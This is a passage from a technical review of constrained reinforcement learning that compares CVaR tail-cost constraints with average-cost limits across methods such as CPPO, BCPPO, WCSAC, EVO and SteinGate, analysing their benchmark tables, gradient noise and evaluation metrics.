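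The required level β also changes from batch to batch. Ying and colleagues set it to the mean reward of the worst episodes in the previous batch, using a larger share of episodes than the constraint does. For example, the worst tenth of episodes might have to match the mean reward of the worst fifth in the previous batch. The worst tenth of a batch never averages more than its worst fifth, so the constraint remains unmet unless the policy keeps improving its worst episodes.

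A constraint on low rewards can reduce safety. If a robot earns little in some episodes because it steers carefully around a cluster of hazards, the constraint pushes it to earn more in those episodes.

The original CPPO experiments used five simulated walking, running and swimming tasks with no separate cost and no average-cost baseline, so they cannot show whether a CVaR limit on cost beats a lower limit on average cost. Over ten seeds, CPPO earned more reward than ordinary PPO on every task, including 3,145 against 2,726 on Hopper. Adding a constraint cannot raise the highest achievable reward, so CPPO must have trained better. Ying and colleagues suggest that penalising low-reward episodes also helps average reward.

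Kim and Oh later adapted CPPO to costs, and their version did worse than CPO in the TRC study. Hou and colleagues built another version, which finds the episodes whose total cost lies in the upper tail, multiplies their cost signal by up to 1/α, and ignores the cost of all other episodes. Their paper defines the cost limit as a bound on the batch's mean cost and describes no separate CVaR limit for CPPO. This version may therefore be closer to tail-weighted training under an average-cost limit than to a true CVaR constraint.

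CPPO also had very little data to find the tail. Most runs used batches of 1,024 steps, about one episode of the Goal task, and many runs on two tasks used only 256. If CPPO set its threshold from a single batch, every episode would count as part of the tail, and the method would treat all cost alike.

### Seven methods and an artificial cost

Hou and colleagues trained seven methods on five tasks with five seeds, giving 175 runs of about one million steps each. Three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium were Goal1, Button1 and Push1, in which the robot pushes a box to a target. The other two were the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant.

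Hou and colleagues replaced the usual costs with an artificial one. Each step adds a small cost that grows with the size of the robot's action, plus a further 5 or 10, depending on the task, if a single number combining the robot's sensor readings is unusually large. This extra penalty is meant to produce rare spikes. They describe the cost as a stress test, since the same reading does not indicate the same physical event on different robots. On Goal1, entering a hazard does not itself add any cost.

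CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, which all constrain average cost, came from the OmniSafe library. Hou and colleagues implemented the other PPO methods themselves, including CPPO and a quantile version of PPO. In the quantile version, the critic predicts 32 quantiles of future cost and adds the highest ones to the cost signal.

BCPPO limits average cost and adds a penalty for disagreement among five critics, each trained on a different random selection of the data to predict the expected future cost of an action. The penalty is proportional to the standard deviation of their predictions. This is not a CVaR constraint. If an action costs 100 with a probability of 5% and nothing otherwise, five well-trained critics will all predict 5, and the penalty will be close to zero despite the heavy tail. The penalty also has no effect when the weight on average cost is zero, as it was in about 86% of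 BCPPO's updates.

Costs in the table are averages per step. CVaR is at α = 0.05, which for 20 test episodes is the cost of the costliest episode. Each cell gives the reward, then the mean cost, with CVaR in brackets.

| Method | Goal1 | Button1 | Push1 | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cost limit* | *0.65* | *0.65* | *0.65* | *0.0159* | *3.4* |
| CPPO | 17.1; 0.021 (0.053) | 14.2; 0.177 (0.275) | 0.19; 0.128 (0.284) | 607; 0.008 (0.009) | 910; 0.025 (0.067) |
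| Quantile PPO | 10.0; 0.156 (0.349) | 18.6; 0.273 (0.416) | 0.32; 0.143 (0.282) | 533; 0.010 (0.011) | 797; 0.050 (0.123) |
| BCPPO | 17.4; 0.123 (0.173) | 15.3; 0.152 (0.254) | 0.72; 0.098 (0.198) | 773; 0.012 (0.013) | 1,287; 0.117 (0.159) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 18.8; 1.461 (2.013) | 14.8; 0.997 (1.353) | 0.41; 0.435 (1.332) | 3,498; 0.089 (0.099) | 3,943; 0.480 (0.540) |
| CPO | 25.1; 1.117 (1.695) | 20.4; 1.049 (1.455) | 0.31; 0.691 (1.464) | 2,341; 0.013 (0.015) | 4,574; 0.652 (0.749) |
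| FOCOPS | 16.3; 2.358 (3.463) | 10.0; 1.609 (2.457) | −0.29; 2.290 (6.203) | 3,223; 0.138 (0.180) | 3,792; 0.596 (0.674) |

On Goal1 and Button1, CPPO earns similar rewards to PPO-Lagrangian with a fraction of the tail cost, but its mean cost is lower by a similar or larger factor. On Goal1, its CVaR is 97% lower than PPO-Lagrangian's and its mean cost is 99% lower. The ratio of the highest episode cost to the mean was larger for CPPO than for PPO-Lagrangian on every task except Push1. As with TRC, a larger ratio is partly expected when costly events become rarer, but it is no sign of a tail-specific effect.

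### Limits missed and limits that never applied

The average-cost baselines exceeded their cost limits in ten of fifteen cases. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded its limit on Goal1, Button1 and Hopper, where its mean cost was more than five times the limit. CPO exceeded its limit on Goal1, Button1 and, narrowly, Push1, and FOCOPS did on every task except Ant. In these cases the baselines failed to control average cost, which would count as a failure under any form of constraint.

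Short training may be one reason for the violations. Gao and colleagues and Chemingui and colleagues, whose tests appear below, trained for ten million steps instead of one million. The OmniSafe methods also used batches of 2,048 steps, so PPO-Lagrangian had fewer than 500 chances to adjust its penalty weight. Hou and colleagues converted these methods to costs per step but did not retune them, and they say that the violation results describe these particular configurations.

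CPPO had the opposite problem and finished far below its limit. On Goal1, its mean cost was 3% of the limit and its CVaR was 8%. A limit of 0.65 on either statistic would have allowed much higher costs, so constraining CVaR instead of the mean cannot explain why CPPO's costs were so low.

The results on Ant depend heavily on the code. The cost limit of 3.4 was so loose that none of the PPO methods came near it. BCPPO's weight on cost was positive in only 0.1% of updates, so on this task it was almost the same as unconstrained PPO. PPO-Lagrangian also finished far below the limit, so its constraint should not have held it back either, yet it earned three times as much reward. The training settings differed considerably, with OmniSafe's version making 20 update iterations on each batch and the in-house version making three passes over a batch half the size. CPPO shares the in-house code, so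 its low reward on Ant is not evidence against CVaR constraints. Its low cost is not evidence for them either, because a robot that has learned to run only weakly may also use smaller actions, which incur less cost.

On Hopper, CPO earned a reward of 2,341 with a CVaR of 0.015, while CPPO earned 607 with a CVaR of 0.009. CPO's reward had a standard deviation of 1,353 across seeds, so a conventional 95% interval for the difference extends from about 60 to 3,400. CPO's average CVaR was also below 0.0159, so policies that met that number as a CVaR limit could evidently earn far more than CPPO did, and CPPO's training must have missed them. Constraining CVaR need not prevent high reward, since Hou and colleagues' version of WCSAC, which also targets CVaR but learns from stored experience, earned 3,129 on Hopper with a CVaR of 0.016. However, it performed badly on the other four tasks.

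Episode costs on Hopper also had almost no tail to constrain. BCPPO's five Hopper policies never triggered a cost spike in 100 test episodes, so their entire cost came from the size of their actions. For most methods, the costliest episode was within about 15% of the mean, so a CVaR limit and a slightly lower limit on average cost would allow nearly the same policies.

Even on Goal1, the spikes were less like rare disasters than their name suggests. In 100 test episodes, BCPPO's five policies triggered 1,169 spikes, all from two of the policies. At 10 per spike, these account for nearly all of BCPPO's mean cost. CPO's mean cost was nine times as high, so if its action costs were similar, it triggered a spike in about 11% of steps. Events that frequent partly average out within an episode, as the hundred separate crossings did on Route A. Much of the risk then depends on which training run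 a designer deploys, which a constraint on a single policy's episodes does not address.

### An average limit in the same code

The appendix has a better baseline for CPPO. Hou and colleagues switched off BCPPO's disagreement penalty on three tasks to measure its effect, which left their own implementation of PPO with a limit on average cost. They trained these agents for only 500,000 steps, half as many as CPPO.

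| Task | Method | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button1 | In-house PPO, average limit | 15.1 | 0.216 | 0.356 |
| Button1 | CPPO | 14.2 | 0.177 | 0.275 |
| Button1 | PPO-Lagrangian from OmniSafe | 14.8 | 0.997 | 1.353 |
| Push1 | In-house PPO, average limit | 0.80 | 0.305 | 0.550 |
| Push1 | CPPO | 0.19 | 0.128 | 0.284 |
| Push1 | PPO-Lagrangian from OmniSafe | 0.41 | 0.435 | 1.332 |
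| Hopper | In-house PPO, average limit | 534 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Hopper | CPPO | 607 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| Hopper | PPO-Lagrangian from OmniSafe | 3,498 | 0.089 | 0.099 |

Most of CPPO's advantage in tail cost over PPO-Lagrangian disappears when CPPO is compared with the in-house version that limits average cost. On Hopper, the two perform almost identically. On Button1, CPPO's CVaR is 23% lower and its mean cost is 18% lower. On Push1, CPPO's CVaR is 48% lower, but its mean cost is 58% lower and it earns less reward.

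The longer training could account for these remaining differences. On Button1, BCPPO's mean cost was 47% lower after a million steps than after 500,000, and on Push1 it was 66% lower. The results are also noisy. When Hou and colleagues raised the weight of BCPPO's penalty on Push1 from 0.10 to 0.15, CVaR rose from 0.19 to 0.52. It reached 0.74 at a weight of 0.25, then fell to 0.35 at 0.40. Strengthening the penalty should not make CVaR rise and then fall, so a gap of 0.27 between CPPO and the average-limit version could easily be chance.

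The comparison is still imperfect because the average-limit version uses BCPPO's penalty-weight adjustment and its rescaling of reward and cost, which CPPO may not share. But it isolates the effect of how the agent treats the tail better than the main table does, and it gives little reason to think that this treatment mattered much.

### Eighteen policies out of 175

Hou and colleagues found that 18 of the 175 policies, about 10%, met the limit on mean cost but exceeded it on CVaR. This outcome was almost impossible for the 30 PPO and CPO policies trained on Ant because the limit there was loose. Excluding those 30 raises the share only to about 12%.

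In the averages over five seeds, only one of the fifteen combinations of task and average-cost baseline kept its mean cost within the limit while its CVaR exceeded it. That was PPO-Lagrangian on Push1, with a mean cost of 0.435 against a limit of 0.65 and a CVaR of 1.332. WCSAC, which is supposed to control the tail, also met the limit on average but exceeded it in CVaR on Push1, with a mean of 0.608 and a CVaR of 1.078.

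PPO-Lagrangian's CVaR on Push1 was about three times its mean cost. If that ratio held, lowering the mean cost to about 0.21 would bring CVaR down to 0.65. Hou and colleagues did not vary the limits, so we don't know how much this would have reduced reward. No method averaged a reward above 0.80 on this task, so there was little reward to lose.

The count of 18 is rough. One bad episode out of 20 is enough for a policy to be counted, while a policy whose bad episodes are equally severe but rarer can be left out. The count also depends on the cost limits. Hou and colleagues set Hopper's limit at 85% of the cost of one short preliminary run and took the limit for the three navigation tasks from earlier work. With lower limits, some of the 18 policies would also have failed on average cost, and some policies that passed on both measures would have been counted.

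### Average limits that adjust themselves

Two newer methods build on CPO and aim to keep nearly every episode within the limit. Both resemble CPO with an automatically lowered limit on average cost, and neither constrains CVaR.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced EVO. It collects the episodes that cost more than the mean and fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for values above a threshold, to the excess. From the fitted curve it calculates a margin and requires

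mean cost + margin ≤ d

The left side of EVO's constraint estimates a high percentile of the cost return by adding a margin to the mean. If costs are exponential and the target is the 95th percentile, the margin is about twice the mean, so a limit of 25 is equivalent to an average-cost limit of about 8.3. EVO recalculates the margin as the agent changes but holds it fixed within each update, so the constraint pushes the policy in the same direction as CPO's would, towards a lower mean cost. EVO also replays extreme episodes more often during training, which simply lowering the average-cost limit would not do.

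Gao and colleagues compared EVO with CPO, WCSAC, PPO-Lagrangian and other methods at a cost limit of 25, using six seeds and ten million steps. EVO kept costs within the limit far more reliably, with rewards they describe as comparable to CPO's. They varied the limit only for EVO, from 0 to 35, so they did not test CPO with a lower limit. The closest they came was a test that replaced the fitted margin with a constant one, which also kept costs within the limit but reduced reward. They tried only one constant, so the test doesn't show how well the best constant would do, and the lower reward could have come from choosing one that was too large.

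They also compare CVaR with average cost, scoring each method by its average reward divided by the share of episodes that exceed the limit, with a small constant added to that share. WCSAC scored higher than CPO on four of eight tasks and lower on the other four. EVO scored highest on seven.

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) divides each episode's cost by the limit and counts everything above the limit as 1. It then measures how far the distribution of these values departs from a reference distribution representing acceptable behaviour. If the departure is small enough, the next update increases reward without regard to cost. Otherwise, it reduces cost without regard to reward. SteinGate responds to how often episodes exceed the limit, but not to how far they exceed it. With a limit of 25, it treats costs of 26 and 900 the same, whereas CVaR would distinguish them.

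The reference distribution effectively requires a low average cost. For episodes whose cost is above zero but below the limit, its mean is two-sevenths of the limit, or about 7 when the limit is 25. A stricter reference distribution with a mean of about 2.3 reduced reward.

Chemingui and colleagues compared SteinGate with CPO and EVO at a limit of 25, again with six seeds and ten million steps. The table gives the share of episodes within the limit during the last fifth of training, followed by the average reward of those episodes.

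| Task | CPO | EVO | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 26%; 19.2 | 99%; 3.7 | 99%; 9.8 |
| Car Goal | 26%; 22.9 | 100%; 3.2 | 100%; 12.7 |
| Point Circle | 78%; 47.2 | 99%; 44.3 | 99%; 46.2 |
| Car Circle | 58%; 18.2 | 100%; 15.6 | 100%; 16.8 |

EVO's rewards on the Goal tasks are far below CPO's, contrary to what Gao and colleagues reported. Their published code doesn't document several settings, and Chemingui and colleagues chose values after a limited search. EVO might do better with other values, so its results here are weak evidence of what an adaptive margin can achieve.

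On the Circle tasks, where a robot earns reward for circling quickly and incurs cost for crossing a boundary, tail safety required little loss of reward. SteinGate kept at least 99% of episodes within the limit and earned 2% less reward than CPO with the Point robot and 8% less with the Car. No constraint, CVaR or otherwise, could recover much more than those differences.

The Goal tasks leave more room for improvement, since SteinGate earned only about half as much reward as CPO there. But CPO's agents exceeded a cost of 25 in three-quarters of episodes, so their rewards do not show how much an agent can earn under an average-cost limit strict enough to keep it safe. If episode costs were exponentially distributed, an agent with a mean cost of about 6 would keep roughly 99% of its episodes within 25. Chemingui and colleagues varied only SteinGate's limit, between 10 and 40, and did not run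 CPO with a limit of 6 or include a CVaR-constrained method.

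## Does the agent act differently in its worst episodes, or only more cautiously?

None of the PPO comparisons describes what the agents did in their worst episodes. A CVaR-constrained agent might keep further away from every hazard, as an agent with a lower average limit would. Or it might replace a risky strategy that usually incurs little cost with a steadier one whose mean cost is the same or higher. Its CVaR would then fall while its mean cost did not, which would be good evidence of a tail-specific effect, because a lower average limit is meant to reduce the mean. A tail-specific effect is still possible without this pattern, since an agent can become both steadier and more cautious.

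### A buyer who pays more on average

The clearest example comes from a small problem without neural networks. In their work on percentile criteria, Chow and colleagues trained a buyer who has 20 steps to purchase some goods. The price starts at 1, and at each step it either doubles, with 65% probability, or halves. Waiting costs 0.1 per step, the buyer never pays more than 5, and future costs are discounted by 5% per step. The buyer minimises the expected total cost, either without a constraint or with CVaR at α = 0.05 limited to 3. Chow and colleagues used two algorithms, a policy gradient that learns from whole episodes and an actor-critic that also learns to predict costs, and simulated each trained buyer 10,000 times.

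| Algorithm | CVaR limit | Mean cost | Standard deviation | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | None | 1.18 | 1.07 | 4.46 |
| Policy gradient | 3 | 2.00 | 0.06 | 2.00 |
| Actor-critic | None | 1.11 | 0.61 | 3.33 |
| Actor-critic | 3 | 1.34 | 0.35 | 2.21 |

With the policy gradient, the mean cost rose by 70% and CVaR fell by 55%. The constrained buyer avoided very high costs but also gave up bargains, and paid about 2 almost every time. The experiment has no run with a limit on expected cost, but one would add little. The unconstrained buyer already aims for the lowest possible expected cost, so a limit on it would either leave the policy unchanged or be impossible to meet.

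The size of the trade-off is less certain. The CVaR of 2.00 is well below the limit of 3, which Chow and colleagues attribute to a local optimum. The published settings also imply that buying immediately costs 1, which is lower than the mean and CVaR of all four trained buyers. Either the experiment used different settings or none of the buyers learned the best policy, so shortening the tail did not require a higher mean.

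Chow and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulator that selects advertisements for returning website visitors, where the constraint applied to the visitors with the fewest clicks. With the policy gradient, the average number of clicks fell by 28%, while the average for the worst 5% of visitors rose from 0.04 to 0.13.

### Two ways past a guard

A deep reinforcement learning agent faces a similar choice in GuardedMaze, a grid world used in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025). The agent can reach its goal by a short route that a guard sometimes blocks, or by a long route with a fixed cost. It can't see in advance whether the guard is there. It loses one point of reward for each of its first 32 steps and gains 16 for reaching the goal, so the short route gives more reward than the long one, and never arriving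 gives the least.

| Route | Cost return | Mean, guard present 15% of the time | Mean, guard present 10% of the time | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 with the guard, otherwise 2 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 20 |
| Long | Always 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The limit of 5 allows an average-cost agent to take the short route but doesn't allow a CVaR agent to. When the guard is present 10% of the time, the long route has the higher mean cost, as in the three-route example, so no average limit would make an agent prefer the long route. At 15%, the short route has the higher mean cost, and an average limit of 4 would rule it out for an agent that commits to one route. McCarthy and colleagues tested only the limit of 5.

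Each method ran for 500,000 steps on ten seeds. SAC-Lagrangian, which limits average cost, took the short route every time. WCSAC, which limits CVaR, learned the long route in six of ten seeds at 15% and in three of ten at 10%. The three agents at 10% are the best evidence here that a deep CVaR method can choose a route that lowering the average-cost limit would never produce.

The other WCSAC agents got stuck and took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues think WCSAC overestimated the cost of the long route and therefore explored it too little to correct the estimate. They had already added a bonus for entering a cell on that route because agents in early experiments stopped in a corner of the maze.

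The paper's proposed method, ORAC, changes how WCSAC explores. It trains several critics and measures how much their predictions differ for each action. When choosing what to try, it scores uncertain actions as having higher reward and lower tail cost than the critics' average prediction. The trained policy still learns from WCSAC's usual updates. With this change, all ten seeds learned the long route at 15% and eight did at 10%. Both methods used the same CVaR constraint, so WCSAC's excessive caution came from poor exploration rather than the constraint.

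The effect is much harder to see in tasks without such a clear choice. McCarthy and colleagues also ran shortened versions of two navigation tasks, with a cost limit of 10.

| Task | Method | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 15.5 | 31.0 |
| Point Goal | WCSAC, α = 0.25 | 32.1 | 3.9 | 10.6 |
| Point Goal | ORAC, α = 0.25 | 32.8 | 3.9 | 10.0 |
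| Point Button | SAC-Lagrangian | 14.6 | 19.7 | 36.1 |
| Point Button | WCSAC, α = 0.25 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 11.4 |
| Point Button | ORAC, α = 0.25 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 12.7 |

WCSAC's mean cost was about 75% lower than SAC-Lagrangian's on both tasks, and its CVaR was about 67% lower. The calculation used earlier for TRC gives a CVaR of 11.7 on Point Goal and 12.7 on Point Button if the robot only had fewer encounters, each as severe as before. The CVaR agents' results are at or slightly below those values, so any tail-specific effect would be small. Part of the difference also comes from SAC-Lagrangian failing to keep its mean cost within its limit.

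A third task, CityLearn, simulates a building whose power supply sometimes fails for hours. The agent controls the temperature and can store electricity in a battery. Compared with SAC-Lagrangian, ORAC reduced both the mean cost and CVaR at α = 0.05 by 18%, which looks like general caution. But during outages, the temperature was outside its permitted band 65% of the time with ORAC, 70% with WCSAC and 73% with SAC-Lagrangian. Because ORAC did better than WCSAC during outages despite a slightly higher mean cost, McCarthy and colleagues suggest that it may have concentrated more on outages than on ordinary hours. If the agent had learned to save electricity for outages, however, one would expect it to leave a smaller share of energy demand unmet during them, and that share was no lower than with SAC-Lagrangian.

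### Fewer steps in the hazard

An agent that can change only how much risk it takes cannot show a tail-specific effect. *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, 2023) tested such a case in a maze with two hazardous areas. In its method, CoSHRL, a trained agent moves between nearby points and a search algorithm plans the whole route. The search adds up the predicted cost distributions of the segments and rejects any route whose CVaR exceeds the limit of 10. Only the search uses α, so all three versions share the same trained agent and differ only in the constraint.

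Each step inside a hazard costs 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. Lu and colleagues ran each version 100 times.

| α in the constraint | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.9 | CVaR at α = 0.5 | CVaR at α = 0.1 | Episodes above 10 | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.90 | 8.47 | 10.20 | 14.67 | 16% | 47.8 |
| 0.5 | 6.68 | 7.31 | 9.20 | 13.22 | 11% | 48.6 |
| 0.1 | 6.47 | 7.06 | 8.86 | 12.11 | 7% | 48.6 |

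As α fell from 0.9 to 0.1, mean cost fell by 18% and CVaR at α = 0.1 fell by 17%. The agent's reward is the negative of its path length, which grew by less than 2%. The strictest version still exceeded its CVaR limit, which Lu and colleagues attribute to approximations in the predicted distributions.

The equal reductions follow from how the task generates costs. A path with n steps in the hazard has a mean cost of n and a standard deviation of √(2n/3), so the planner can reduce tail costs only by spending fewer steps there. For a single path, a CVaR limit of 10 at α = 0.1 allows about 6.4 hazard steps, and so does an average cost limit of 6.4.

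### Can the agent tell that an episode is going badly?

The agents in GuardedMaze can choose the long route before anything goes wrong. Reacting during a bad episode is harder, because the best action may depend on the cost already incurred. According to *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023), the agent needs to know only its current state and how much of an initial budget remains.

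*Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) gives a rule that uses this information. The planner permits an action only if the cost so far, plus the worst cost that could follow, stays within the value at risk of the best CVaR policy. Among the permitted actions, it picks those with the best expected value. An agent that has incurred little cost so far can therefore take risks that the rule would forbid after a high-cost start. These results concern agents that optimise CVaR directly. *Saute RL* (2022) notes that the form of the best policy under a CVaR constraint may still be an open question.

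Deep CVaR agents do not always track the cost already incurred in an episode. Tetteh and Fleming's OQ-SAC penalises the predicted tail cost from the current state onwards, regardless of what the robot has incurred so far. They plotted the running cost of 40 episodes for one OQ-SAC agent per task. In the highest-cost navigation episodes, violations kept accumulating over large parts of the episode. The curve would level off if the robot became more careful after a bad start.

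Giving agents the running cost did not solve the problem. In another test, Tetteh and Fleming gave agents the unspent fraction of a 25-unit cost budget as an extra input and replaced their reward with a penalty once they had overspent. On the easier Goal task, none of the four settings produced agents that kept CVaR within 25 and still earned useful reward. The test did not use a CVaR constraint, but it did give agents the information they needed to react.

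*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* compares two CVaR methods, VIA and CVaR-CPO, in which the agent observes a running budget. Both used the same underlying learning algorithm and network size, yet VIA collided with obstacles in 1.7% of episodes and CVaR-CPO in 24%. RCPO, which constrains average cost and has no running budget, collided in 4%. The gap between the two CVaR methods was much larger than the gap between VIA and RCPO, which may amount to only one or two collisions.

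### Average-cost agents with short tails

Penalising average cost can also remove the tail of high-cost episodes. Tetteh and Fleming ran a version of OQ-SAC on HalfCheetah and Hopper that penalised the mean of the predicted costs instead of the worst quarter, with the same penalty weight. Every seed on both tasks kept CVaR at α = 0.1 within 25, and on Hopper the average-cost version earned more reward than the full method.

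Those robots incur cost only when they exceed a speed limit, and they can control their speed in every episode. On HalfCheetah, the full method reduced cost to zero, so the mean and CVaR were the same. The results therefore do not show that an average-cost penalty would work as well when some cost is unavoidable or depends on luck.

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) gives an example where an average-cost method made better use of the leeway its limit allowed. In the paper's Circle2D tasks, an agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a forbidden circle. It starts on the right, but a corridor on the left leads nearer to the centre. The paper compares WCSAC at α = 0.5 with SAC-LB, which limits average cost using a penalty that rises smoothly near the limit.

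On the level with an open forbidden area and no extra dead ends, WCSAC and SAC-LB had nearly the same CVaR at α = 0.5 (0.66 and 0.67), but SAC-LB earned more reward, −15.6 compared with −18.1. The best possible reward was between −11 and −12. Eckel and colleagues describe WCSAC's policy as safe but very conservative, while SAC-LB's agent followed the edge of the forbidden area. The difference is uncertain with only three seeds, but it is consistent with the GuardedMaze result, where the CVaR agent also did not reach a better policy that its constraint allowed.

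### One long violation or many short ones

Even a clear fall in CVaR does not show that the most serious events became milder, because CVaR uses only each episode's total cost. A robot that touches the edge of forty hazards for one step each has the same total cost as one that stays inside a single hazard for forty steps. If harm grows with the length of a violation, as with overheating, the second robot is in more danger, but no statistic of total cost can distinguish the two robots.

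Eckel and colleagues introduced a measure for this called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). They divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length, take the highest value in each batch of episodes, and average those values across batches. They calculate EMCC separately for each third of training, and it can also be restricted to the worst batches, in the same way as CVaR.

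On the hardest Circle2D level, CPO and WCSAC were both unsafe in 11% of training steps, but WCSAC, which limits tail cost, had longer violations. In the last third of training, its EMCC was 0.50 and CPO's was 0.20, equivalent to runs of 25 and 10 unsafe steps in a 50-step episode. The real difference may be larger, because CPO's batches contained ten episodes and WCSAC's only one, which should have raised CPO's figure. After training, WCSAC's mean cost was almost zero and CPO's was 8.3, against a limit of 5, so the EMCC figures describe the danger during training, not the danger of the finished agent.

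A low EMCC can also be misleading. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest value on that level, 0.19, because it took the most direct path across the forbidden area. It did so in every episode and finished with a mean cost of 9.

Total cost can even be higher for a safe episode than for a crash. In the robot navigation study that introduced VIA, each step within half a metre of an obstacle costs 1, and a collision ends the episode. A robot that drives straight into an obstacle may therefore have a total cost of only one or two, while one that passes slowly and safely alongside it may reach ten. VIA had a slightly higher average cost than RCPO, 1.52 against 1.17, and slightly fewer collisions. This looks like the pattern found with the buyer, but it could just as well be because the cost doesn't measure the harm of a crash. A CVaR limit on this cost would discourage long, close passes more than quick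 collisions.

### Reading a results table

The most useful check is to calculate the percentage change in the mean and in CVaR, using the same α for both agents. If the mean rises while CVaR falls, as for Chow and colleagues' buyer, the constraint has changed the kind of risk the agent takes. If both fall by about the same percentage, as in the hierarchical maze, a lower limit on the mean is the simpler explanation. If CVaR falls by less than the mean, as for TRC, the result is inconclusive.

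Box plots are a poor substitute for CVaR. If 80% of episodes have a cost of 5 and the rest have a cost of 100, the mean is 24 and the third quartile is 5. Both are below a limit of 25, but CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100.

Reward is then needed to check that the agent is still doing its task. The stuck agents in GuardedMaze avoided the guard by going nowhere, much as WCSAC's robot did in the Jackal experiment. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, which limits CVaR at the level of single steps, reports zero cost on four navigation tasks over the last ten episodes. On Button, reward fell from 24.3 with unconstrained PPO to 2.6, so the agent must have given up most of the task. On Push, reward rose from 0.9 to 2.4, so caution alone cannot explain the result. The study has no average-cost baseline, so it is unclear whether an average limit near zero would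 have produced the same behaviour.

Average reward can fail to show that an agent is safe only when it does nothing, so Tetteh and Fleming plotted reward against cost for each episode. On the harder Goal task, OQ-SAC's safe episodes earned almost no reward. On the easier Button task, some safe episodes earned a high reward, but only 7% of all episodes were safe.

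## What does a CVaR constraint cost in data, reward and tuning?

To enforce a CVaR limit, an algorithm has to learn from the highest-cost episodes, and a training run contains few of them. In a batch of 100 episodes, the worst 10% is ten episodes and the worst 2% is two. An average-cost constraint can use every episode in which the agent incurred any cost.

### Two episodes out of a hundred

The scarcity matters most for the gradient, the direction in which the optimiser should change the policy. *Return Capping* (2025) gives the standard sampled formula for the CVaR of reward. For cost, it becomes

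(1/(αN)) × sum over tail episodes of (Z − ν) × g

where N is the number of episodes, Z is an episode's cost, ν is the cost at the edge of the tail, and g is the direction that makes that episode's actions more likely. The algorithm steps the opposite way. An episode that costs less than ν contributes nothing, even if it was nearly as bad.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*, measure the resulting noise by relative variance, the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. Their revised version, *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, proves that for the sampled CVaR gradient this is at least

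(1 − α)/(αN)

for every policy, as long as no group of episodes ties at the edge of the tail. For the gradient of the mean, the share of episodes with any cost takes the place of α. If every episode has some cost, the minimum is zero.

The table applies this to 100 episodes with exponential costs and a mean of 10. The standard errors treat ν as known.

| Statistic | Episodes that contribute | True value | Standard error | Minimum relative error of the gradient |
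|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | 10 | 1.0 (10%) | None |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | 10 | 33 | 4.4 (13%) | 30% |
| CVaR at α = 0.02 | 2 | 49 | 10 (20%) | 70% |

CVaR estimates are only moderately noisier than estimates of the mean, but their gradients are much noisier. If individual episodes are equally informative in both cases, the relative variance of the CVaR gradient is about 1/α times that of the mean's gradient. A CVaR method would then need about 1,000 episodes at α = 0.1, or 5,000 at α = 0.02, to match the accuracy an average-cost method gets from 100. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same 1/α loss in data efficiency for agents that maximise the CVaR of reward.

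The gradient estimate can be inaccurate even when the CVaR estimate is accurate. If episode costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the worst 2% of episodes have costs between 98 and 100, so averaging just two of them estimates the CVaR to within about one unit. The gradient estimate still depends on what the agent happened to do in those two episodes.

The extra noise disappears when at most a fraction α of episodes have any cost, because the tail then contains every costly episode and CVaR uses the same data as the mean. In that case CVaR equals the mean divided by α, so a lower limit on the mean imposes the same constraint. The two constraints can differ only when some costly episodes fall outside the tail, and the CVaR gradient then discards the data from those episodes.

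Small tails can also make the CVaR gradient vanish. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) points out that this can happen when all the tail episodes have the same outcome. Suppose an untrained robot crashes in 30% of episodes, always at a cost of 100. The cost threshold for the worst 10% of episodes is then 100, and no episode exceeds it, so the CVaR gradient is zero. The gradient of the mean cost would still discourage crashing.

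The second problem is that small samples tend to understate CVaR. This bias never goes away if the batch size is constant, so *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) requires batches that grow during training. PPO and CPO normally keep the batch size constant.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* shows that drawing episodes directly from the tail would recover the lost factor of 1/α. Its method approximates this by generating difficult situations more often, which *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes requires at least partial control over the environment's randomness. A simulator can place more hazards in a robot's way, but a robot learning in a real building can only learn from the hazards it happens to meet. Other methods spread the tail penalty over individual steps so that all episodes contribute to the update.

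### Three tasks with a 2% limit

Tangri and Calliess tested how much this noise matters. They trained 30 seeds per method on three tasks, aiming for at most 2% of episodes to exceed a cost limit. The tasks were EcoAnt, the battery-limited walking task; PointGoal, a version of the Goal task; and IcyLake, a small grid where the agent can cross slippery ice or slower deep snow.

Two of the baselines, CPPO and CVaR-CPO, constrain CVaR at α = 0.02. CVaR-CPO, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, uses a critic that predicts the distribution of future cost. Tangri and Calliess gave it CPO's trust-region update. Keeping CVaR within the limit guarantees that no more than 2% of episodes exceed the limit, so both methods had to meet a stricter requirement than the one the study used to judge them.

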